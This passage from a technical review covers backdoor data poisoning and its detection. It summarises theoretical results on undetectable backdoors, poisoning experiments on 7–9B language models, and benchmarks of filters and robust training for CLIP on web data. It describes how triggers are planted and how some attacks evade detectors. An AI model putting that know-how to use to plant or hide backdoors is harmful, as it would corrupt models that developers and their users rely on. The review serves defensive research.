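Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked when poisoning can plant a backdoor. They define a classifier family's memorisation capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that it can learn with arbitrary labels while still classifying all the ordinary data correctly. For example, if the top-left pixel is black (0) in every clean picture, a linear classifier's weight on that pixel has no effect on clean pictures, so an attacker can set the weight using poisons in which the pixel is white. If the family's memorisation capacity is zero, the attack is impossible. For linear classifiers, the number of poisons required doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, which adds some theoretical support to the idea that attackers need a fixed number of poisons rather than a fixed share of the data.

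Manoj and Blum also proved that, under certain assumptions, filtering out the poisons is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists the backdoor. A resistant classifier helps with filtering because it would call a marked truck a truck, so the developer could use it to find the marked trucks labelled "deer". But the proofs assume that some classifier in the family fits all the clean data perfectly, which is itself an assumption about the data.

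### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

A stronger impossibility result concerns a different attacker. In Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, a customer pays a supplier to train a classifier. The supplier can train it honestly, producing h, or dishonestly, producing h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the supplier can make a slight change to an input that gives whatever answer the supplier wants. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

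|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is a security parameter, such as the length of the key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. With black-box undetectability, the test can only submit inputs and observe the network's outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the test can also use the network's full architecture and weights.

The black-box construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It divides an input into the main content w, one bit y for the desired answer, and some space σ for a signature, perhaps in the lowest bits of certain pixels. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the backdoored classifier returns y. Otherwise, it returns the original classifier's answer. A tester without the key can't produce a valid signature, so even millions of queries would almost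 certainly reveal no difference. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simple network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The supplier draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern and otherwise trains the network honestly on the customer's own data. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) later extended white-box undetectability to networks that the supplier disguises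 with cryptographic obfuscation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended it to the edited weights of standard image classifiers.

An attacker who only plants pictures on the web can't add a signature checker to the network, choose the random numbers used in training or edit the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues thought data poisoning probably wouldn't meet their definition of undetectable, because spectral signatures can find its traces. Adap-Blend has since evaded spectral signatures and three other detectors, but this doesn't prove that it evades every efficient test.

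### Why poisoned labels can't hide a cryptographic secret

An attacker might still hope to plant a cryptographic rule through the data, by labelling many examples according to a secret and letting the network learn it. In October 2026, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this can't work. Let V(x) be 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the rule V enters the training only through the labels of a sample S. Let B be a check of whether the backdoor fires on a given input. Then

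h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a program that takes labelled examples of V and predicts V on new inputs. In other words, the procedure that installs the rule is itself a learner for the rule. If the backdoor fails on 5% of the inputs with a trigger and fires by mistake on 1% of the others, h_S is wrong at most 5% of the time.

A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and recover the rule about equally well. If no efficient method can learn the rule, training can't install it either. A supplier can write a signature check directly into a network, but a poisoner would need the network to learn the check from examples, and then the defender could learn it too.

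Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the first rule, the trigger was present if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the second, each number had a secret weight, and the trigger was present if the weighted sum, reduced modulo 1,024, was at least 512. The table shows balanced accuracy with 10,000 triggered examples, where 50% is chance.

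| Rule | Attacker's backdoor on new inputs | Defender's copy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the second rule, the backdoored models still sorted 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

The result has three important limits for someone defending an image dataset. First, the defender needs examples already labelled as containing the trigger or not, and finding the ones that contain it is most of the problem when 25 poisons are hidden among 50,000 images. Kaneko obtained labels by running trigger inversion on the backdoored model and observing when the backdoor fired. This worked well for triggers made of one or two strings of text, required roughly three times as many examples for three to eight strings, and mostly failed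 for ten.

Second, the proof excludes training inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret. It covers BadNets and similar dirty-label attacks, but Narcissus optimises its trigger and keeps the correct labels, so the proof doesn't seem to cover it. Gradient matching has no trigger rule to recover. Third, all the experiments used text, although the proof doesn't depend on the type of network. Recovering the trigger rule is also a different task from detecting an attack.

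### Judging one input at a time

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton et al., 2024) studies a defender who has the whole model and must decide whether one particular input is a trigger. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some class. An input x* is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. This function must give a different answer from f on x* but disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must tell which.

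With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of being right is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ hides a constant and d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For d = 1,000 and ε = one in ten million, the chance of an error is about 1 in 10,000, ignoring the constant. The defence draws a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from them. So small a sample has about an 80% chance of missing every input that the attacker changed. The defender repeats this many times, takes a vote on the suspect input, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

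If a class of functions can be learned efficiently, it also has an efficient defence. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep branch, which is faster than learning the tree. But no efficient defence exists for a class that includes every Boolean circuit of moderate size, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist.

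This impossibility result again assumes an attacker who writes the function directly, whereas a poisoner has to accept whatever function training produces. The positive results don't transfer neatly to web data either. They assume the trigger is a random ordinary input, which is more like the chosen picture in targeted poisoning than a yellow square, but a real attacker chooses that picture rather than drawing it at random. The VC dimension of a modern network is also so large that the guarantee would require an extremely small ε.

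### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* how a defender might remove even an undetectable backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs without finding any. They assume that the attacker controls the model but not the real world, so if the true labels follow a simple pattern, the defender can use that pattern to correct the model's answers.

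Suppose the true answer is a linear function of the input, and a suspect model f̃ is nearly right on most inputs but may be wrong on the input x* that the attacker cares about. The defender never asks the model about x*. Instead, the defender picks two random points x₁ and x₂ on a line through x*, at distances t₁ and t₂ from it, and extrapolates:

y* = (t₂f̃(x₁) − t₁f̃(x₂)) / (t₂ − t₁)

The method chooses the two points so that each one, taken alone, is a typical input, which means the model is probably right about both. Repeating this and taking the median protects against an occasional point where the model is wrong. However, the method amplifies small errors, because random points in a space with many dimensions tend to lie at nearly the same distance from x*, which makes t₂ − t₁ small. In n dimensions, the error can grow by a factor of about n.

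Adding noise to x* and averaging the answers, as randomised smoothing does, gives no such protection, because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x*. Goldwasser and colleagues also give methods for labels that are close to a polynomial, and for yes-or-no inputs whose labels depend mainly on a few strong patterns. Photographs don't fit these conditions, since whether a picture shows an otter is not close to a linear function of its pixels. A web attacker also controls part of the training data, so the defender would need separate clean data to check that the suspect model is accurate. Retraining on trusted images, as Lukas and Kerschbaum did, is a more practical way to remove a backdoor without finding it, but it has no formal guarantee.

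### Which results apply to poisoned web data

The impossibility results differ mainly in the attacker they assume.

| Result | What the attacker controls | Does it apply to web poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers can match natural features (Khaddaj and colleagues) | Some training images | Yes, especially to clean-label attacks |
| No detector works for every attack (Pichler and colleagues) | Some training examples | Yes, but the worst cases may be harmless |
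| Cryptographically undetectable backdoors (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | The training or its random numbers | No |
| Extensions to obfuscated networks and edited weights (Kalavasis and colleagues; Choudhary and colleagues) | The finished model | No |
| No efficient defence for general circuits (Christiano and colleagues) | The function itself | No |

The cryptographic results become relevant again if a developer starts from somebody else's trained network, even if all the images used afterwards are clean. Only the first two results apply to a developer who trains from scratch with their own code and random numbers. Neither rules out detectors that use outside knowledge, some of which is hard for an attacker to fake. In the otter example, the photographer's original camera files would be much better evidence than any analysis of the published pictures.

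## Do results on small benchmarks hold at web scale?

Most of the evidence that detectors work on real photographs comes from small datasets, most commonly CIFAR-10. LAION-5B is more than 100,000 times as large as CIFAR-10.

In a November 2025 review of 183 defence papers, Abad and colleagues found that researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on a small benchmark, either CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, and roughly 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that the 73% used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that researchers tested most defences on three datasets.

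### Fifteen defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues also ran 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is one faint pattern added to every picture. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the dataset, and ran the defences on clean data too. The experiments that finished took more than 170 days of computing.

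The table shows averages over the attacks and networks at a poison rate of 0.5%. In PDB, the defender plants their own backdoor to override the attacker's.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural attention distillation | 65.1% | 32.0% | 0.1% | 42.9% |
| PDB | 64.6% | 34.3% | Did not finish | Did not finish |
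| Spectral signatures | 53.6% | 41.4% | 14.0% | 83.5% |
| I-BAU | 39.4% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 8.3% | 71.0% | 0.1% |

Neural attention distillation and PDB were among the best defences on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, neural attention distillation reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing, and PDB had not finished after 10 hours. But Abad and colleagues used every defence's default settings, which they admit probably underestimates several of them. A developer who saw such low accuracy would change the settings and try again. The results therefore show that settings chosen on small datasets don't transfer, but the methods might still work with other settings.

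Meta-Sift, which searches for a clean subset of the data, was the only defence that combined near-zero attack success with high accuracy on ImageNet. We can't infer from this that it stops clean-label attacks, because the clean-label attack Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time on ImageNet even without a defence. On CIFAR-100, where Narcissus did work, Meta-Sift suppressed it but left accuracy in single digits. Meta-Sift's accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged only 12.6% even without poisoning, so the attack wasn't the cause of the low accuracy.

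It is odd that a method that selects a subset of the images does so much better with 1,000 classes than with 100, possibly because the ImageNet networks started from clean, pretrained weights. Their accuracy would then stay high, and they might never learn the backdoor, even if Meta-Sift selected its images badly.

When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times, the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. A single good result is therefore weak evidence, even on a small dataset.

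### What a poison rate of 0.5% leaves out

A poisoning rate of 0.5% is 250 images in CIFAR-100 and about 6,400 in ImageNet. Narcissus worked on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.05%, and Carlini and Terzis planted their backdoor in CLIP at 0.01%. An attacker would need two million images to poison 0.5% of LAION-400M, about 50 times as many as they could have controlled by buying $60 worth of expired domains.

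We therefore can't tell from these tests whether a defence can find a few hundred poisons among millions of images, where even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than detections. The poisoning rate in these tests is also impossible for a clean-label attack on one ImageNet class. Each class has about 1,300 images, so poisoning all of them would affect only 0.1% of the dataset.

### What changes when pictures come with captions

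Captioned web data has no fixed classes, so a detector cannot compare images within a class. An attacker can also target any phrase, including one the developer would never think to check.

Captions are also noisy. A photograph of a beach might have the caption "our best summer yet", so a poor match between picture and text is weak evidence of an attack. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, found that the usual similarity scores for poisoned and clean pairs overlap substantially. (This Chen worked on neither activation clustering nor the Blended attack.)

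Web data also contains many near-duplicates. Hundreds of shops may use the same product photograph with the same description, and this repetition looks much like an attacker repeating a trigger. Carlini and Terzis point out that removing exact duplicates won't stop a real attacker, who can add faint noise to each copy or change a few words in the captions. A rare orchid, on the other hand, may appear in only a handful of pictures, and a filter that deletes outliers could easily delete them all.

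### How poisoning CLIP depends on scale

Poisoning CLIP involves a difficulty that doesn't arise with ordinary labels. When CLIP trains on an image with a false caption, it can match the two by moving the image's vector towards the caption's, or the caption's towards the image's. Only moving the image's vector makes the network misclassify pictures. In their 2021 attack, Carlini and Terzis therefore paired their poisoned images with many different captions for the target category, since it is easier for the model to move the images than all the captions.

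Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the dataset. They measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the trigger made different pictures in feature space, because measuring success rates directly would have required training far more models. With 300 poisons, the backdoor was about equally strong whether there were 50,000 training pairs or three million. With 75, it stayed strong up to a million pairs and weakened at two and three million. These results support the view that attackers need a certain number of poisons rather than a certain share, although the number depends somewhat on the dataset's size. Larger networks were easier to attack. One with a million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did.

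The attack's success also depends on the target. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) reports a test of the same kind of attack with 500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. It succeeded at least 94% of the time when the target was a street sign or a ski mask, but almost never when it was a lorikeet or either of two dog breeds, the rottweiler and the komondor. A defence tested on one target may therefore look effective only because the attack was weak.

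### Poisons that stand alone in a small sample

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find such poisons without using classes. CLIP places pictures with similar content close together in feature space. Poisoned pictures share a trigger, so they cluster away from the clean pictures. Each poison has other poisons nearby in the full dataset, but most of them are missing from a small random sample, where its nearest neighbours are distant clean pictures. At a poison rate of 0.01%, there is only about a one in five chance that a poison in a random batch of 2,048 pairs is joined by another.

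The method has five steps:

1. Train a CLIP model on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute the vectors of all the images and captions.
3. For each image q, find k-dist(q), the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among those vectors, with k = 16.
4. Compare that distance with the same distance for each of the image's neighbours.
5. Delete the images with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

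The simplest score for the fourth step is the simplified local outlier factor:

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σₒ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o)

The sum runs over the k nearest neighbours o. If a poisoned image's 16th neighbour is 0.9 away, and each of its neighbours has its own 16th neighbour 0.6 away, the score is 1.5. Ordinary images score close to 1. Huang and colleagues also used DAO, which raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's local dimension, an estimate of how fast the number of points grows with distance. With a local dimension of 4, a ratio of 1.5 becomes about 5.

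They tested the method on the 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) that they could still download. The table gives the AUROC for two kinds of image network. "Distance" means k-dist alone.

| Attack and poison rate | Distance, ResNet-50 | DAO, ResNet-50 | Distance, transformer | DAO, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 0.01% (transformer: 0.1%) | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.953 |
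| Patch with correct captions, 0.07% | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| Blended, 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.845 |
| Three triggers with different targets, 0.1% | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.783 | 0.868 |
| One chosen image, 0.01% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.982 |

Anti-Backdoor Learning's loss score did much worse, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.64 for these attacks on ResNet-50. An image's loss may be too noisy to be useful because training contrasts the image with a different random set of captions each time.

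The results for the transformer are clearly weaker. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any network on what remains. This is sensible, but it doesn't help much against poisons with correct captions. Even with ResNet-50, DAO flags 11.45% of the clean images in order to catch 95% of these poisons, compared with 0.28% for the ordinary patch attack.

For the patch attack, DAO's AUROC stayed above 0.99 at poison rates from 0.01% to 5%, fell to 0.65 at 10%, and recovered when k was 256. The good results at 1% and 5% are a little puzzling because a batch then holds about 20 and 100 poisons respectively, enough to supply all 16 neighbours. A lack of other poisons therefore can't fully explain them.

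Huang and colleagues also tested DAO on Conceptual 12M, a larger dataset of the same kind. Its AUROC was still 0.995 for the patch attack, but fell from 0.971 to 0.897 for poisons with correct captions. This test is closer to web scale, but LAION-5B is nearly 500 times larger than Conceptual 12M.

Huang and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who controlled the training and tried to lower the poisons' outlier scores, but detection became perfect. They argue that evading the method would require accounting for every possible random batch. However, they did not test an attacker who controls only the data and designs pictures to lie close to clean ones. The weaker results for poisons with correct captions suggest that this strategy would work better.

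### A trigger in data that nobody had attacked

Huang and colleagues then applied DAO to the original CC3M data and inspected the images with the highest scores. Some were placeholders with a notice that the image was no longer available, still paired with the missing image's caption. This may help explain why deleting 10% of the dataset hardly changed accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also found similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These appeared 798 times, making up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poison rate that Carlini and Terzis used. Huang and colleagues used a version of Neural Cleanse to search for a patch that would make CLIP match any picture with the cake caption. With their own model, the patch they found worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test pictures. A patch found the same way worked on 98.92% with a public model that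 other developers had trained on Conceptual 12M.

As a check, they searched for a patch that would make any picture match "a photo of great white shark". The patches from two searches worked on only 45.37% and 13.09% of pictures. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the search for the cake trigger began with a picture of the cake, while the shark searches began with random patterns. It still suggests that repeated web images can create a backdoor by accident. A filter that removes the cake pictures makes the model safer, but a researcher who assumes the original data is clean would count each removal as a false alarm. *CleanCLIP* (2023), for example, treats its copy of CC3M as clean before adding 1,500 poisoned examples.

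### Training that resists false captions

Some defences leave the suspect pairs in the data and change the training. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which introduced RoCLIP, explains that pictures of cats tend to move together in feature space because their captions are similar. The training has to prevent a false caption from pulling a cat picture away from the other cats, and the picture from pulling that caption away from similar captions. According to *ToxicTextCLIP*, RoCLIP breaks the link between an image and its false caption by matching each image with the most similar caption in a pool instead of its own. SafeCLIP first trains on images and texts separately, then divides the pairs into a safe and a risky set and trains on each differently.

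Huang and colleagues compared both methods with their own filter, which deleted 10% of the data. The table shows attack success rates with ResNet-50. In the last column, training also used a second objective that compares images with their nearest neighbours.

| Attack | Ordinary training | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Filter, then ordinary training | Filter, then added objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
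| Patch | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch with correct captions | 95.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Blended | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| SIG, a faint striped pattern | 67.3% | 48.2% | 68.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| One chosen image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both training methods stopped the simple patch, but several other attacks still worked. RoCLIP also reduced ImageNet accuracy from about 17% to 12–13% for most attacks. The filter did better and reduced accuracy only slightly, though the team that designed it also ran the comparison. The last row's percentages are less informative than they look because they concern one randomly selected image, so each can only be 0% or 100%.

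The 17% accuracy is a limitation, because OpenAI's CLIP did far better on the same test. Deleting a tenth of the data might do more harm to a model as accurate as CLIP, especially if the deleted pictures are the only examples of rare things.

### A re-test from 2026

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues compared these defences with a detector of their own, CASCADE. It works in two stages:

1. Use an existing captioning model to turn each image into a text vector. Compare how well that vector and the actual caption fit the image, and treat the 100 pairs with the largest gap as probable poisons.
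2. Compare the other captions with the captions of those 100 pairs, except for pairs that the first stage has already accepted as clean. Captions that are unusually similar to them count as poisoned.

The second stage guarantees that at most a chosen share of the poisons it examines will pass as clean, assuming that those poisons and the 100 reference pairs come from the same distribution. If the dataset contains fewer than 100 poisons, some reference pairs must be clean, and in an unpoisoned dataset all of them are.

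At a poison rate of 0.5%, CASCADE had an average AUROC of 0.987 across nine attacks on CC3M. When the attacker knew the method, designed the trigger to resemble the target category and varied the captions, the AUROC fell only to 0.939. To catch every poison in that test, CASCADE had to flag 11.38% of the clean pairs, up from 5.79%. This is a fairly demanding adaptive test because the attacker worked only through the data. But the lowest poison rate in any of the tests was 0.3%, 30 times the rate Carlini and Terzis used.

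The comparison is much less useful as a check on Huang and colleagues' detector, DAO, and can't count as an independent replication. Chen and colleagues specify a ResNet-50, but their AUROC scores for DAO on BadNets, Blended, WaNet and SIG are identical to those Huang and colleagues published for a transformer. Some of Chen and colleagues' numbers also conflict with each other. They report that DAO caught every Blended poison while flagging 3.33% of clean pairs, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.967, but they give 0.845.

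The results for the models they trained after each defence differ somewhat from the earlier comparison. RoCLIP reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 0.33%, where Huang and colleagues had measured 51.4%. RoCLIP and CleanCLIP did poorly against BadCLIP, an attack that optimises its trigger. Its success rate was 47.20% after RoCLIP and 89.60% after CleanCLIP, compared with 11.62% after filtering with DAO and 0.26% after CASCADE.

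Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the models were trained. The clean model in the 2026 tests classified 59.69% of ImageNet pictures correctly, far more than anyone gets by training on CC3M alone, so Chen and colleagues must have started from a model trained on much more data. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) also adds its poisons by fine-tuning, with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. Such tests are relevant to a developer who adapts an existing model, but they don't show what happens when the poisons are in the web data from the start.

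### The cost of cleaning a web dataset

Scoring CC3M took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. On the same hardware, Anti-Backdoor Learning took 4.1 hours. Cognitive Distillation took 11.2 hours because it searches each image for the smallest part that produces the same output.

The 15 minutes don't include training the first model, which takes about 100 GPU-hours. Scoring takes one GPU-hour. If both grow in proportion to the dataset, LAION-400M would need about 18,000 GPU-hours for the first model and 180 for scoring, and LAION-5B would need about 250,000 and 2,500. The developer then has to train the final model, so the filter could roughly double the compute needed for training.

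A smaller first model would take less compute to train, but it might not learn the backdoor well enough to reveal the poisons, since Carlini and Terzis found that small networks often fail to learn backdoors. CASCADE avoids training a first model by using existing models to compute its vectors. The developer then has to trust those models, which someone else may have trained on unchecked web data.

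The computing required also explains why nearly all of this research uses the same three million image-text pairs, from CC3M. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives limited computing resources as the reason for using CC3M instead of a dataset closer in size to CLIP's 400 million pairs.

### What a convincing test would contain

A test at web scale should train the model from scratch on hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs, with the poisoned pairs present from the beginning. It should set the number of poisoned pairs, for example at 3, 30, 300 and 3,000, as well as the rate. Running the same attack on nested subsets of 3 million, 12 million, 100 million and 400 million pairs would show whether detection gets worse as the data grows, which results at a single size cannot show.

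The attacks should include poisons with correct captions, single chosen images, optimised triggers and altered captions like those in *ToxicTextCLIP*. They should have several targets, both common and rare, and researchers should confirm that each attack works when no defence is used. At least one attacker should know the detector and control only the data.

The researchers should also run the detector on an unmodified copy of the dataset and inspect a sample of what it deletes. They should measure accuracy on rare categories separately, because average accuracy on ImageNet would hardly change if a filter removed every picture of a rare orchid. The reported compute should include every model the defence needs.

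Training one model on 400 million pairs takes about 18,000 GPU-hours, so repeating a single setting eight times would take more than 140,000 GPU-hours. Researchers could reduce this by planting several triggers with different targets in one model, as Huang and colleagues did with three triggers, and by repeating only the smaller runs. They would first have to check on a small dataset that the triggers don't make each other easier to find.
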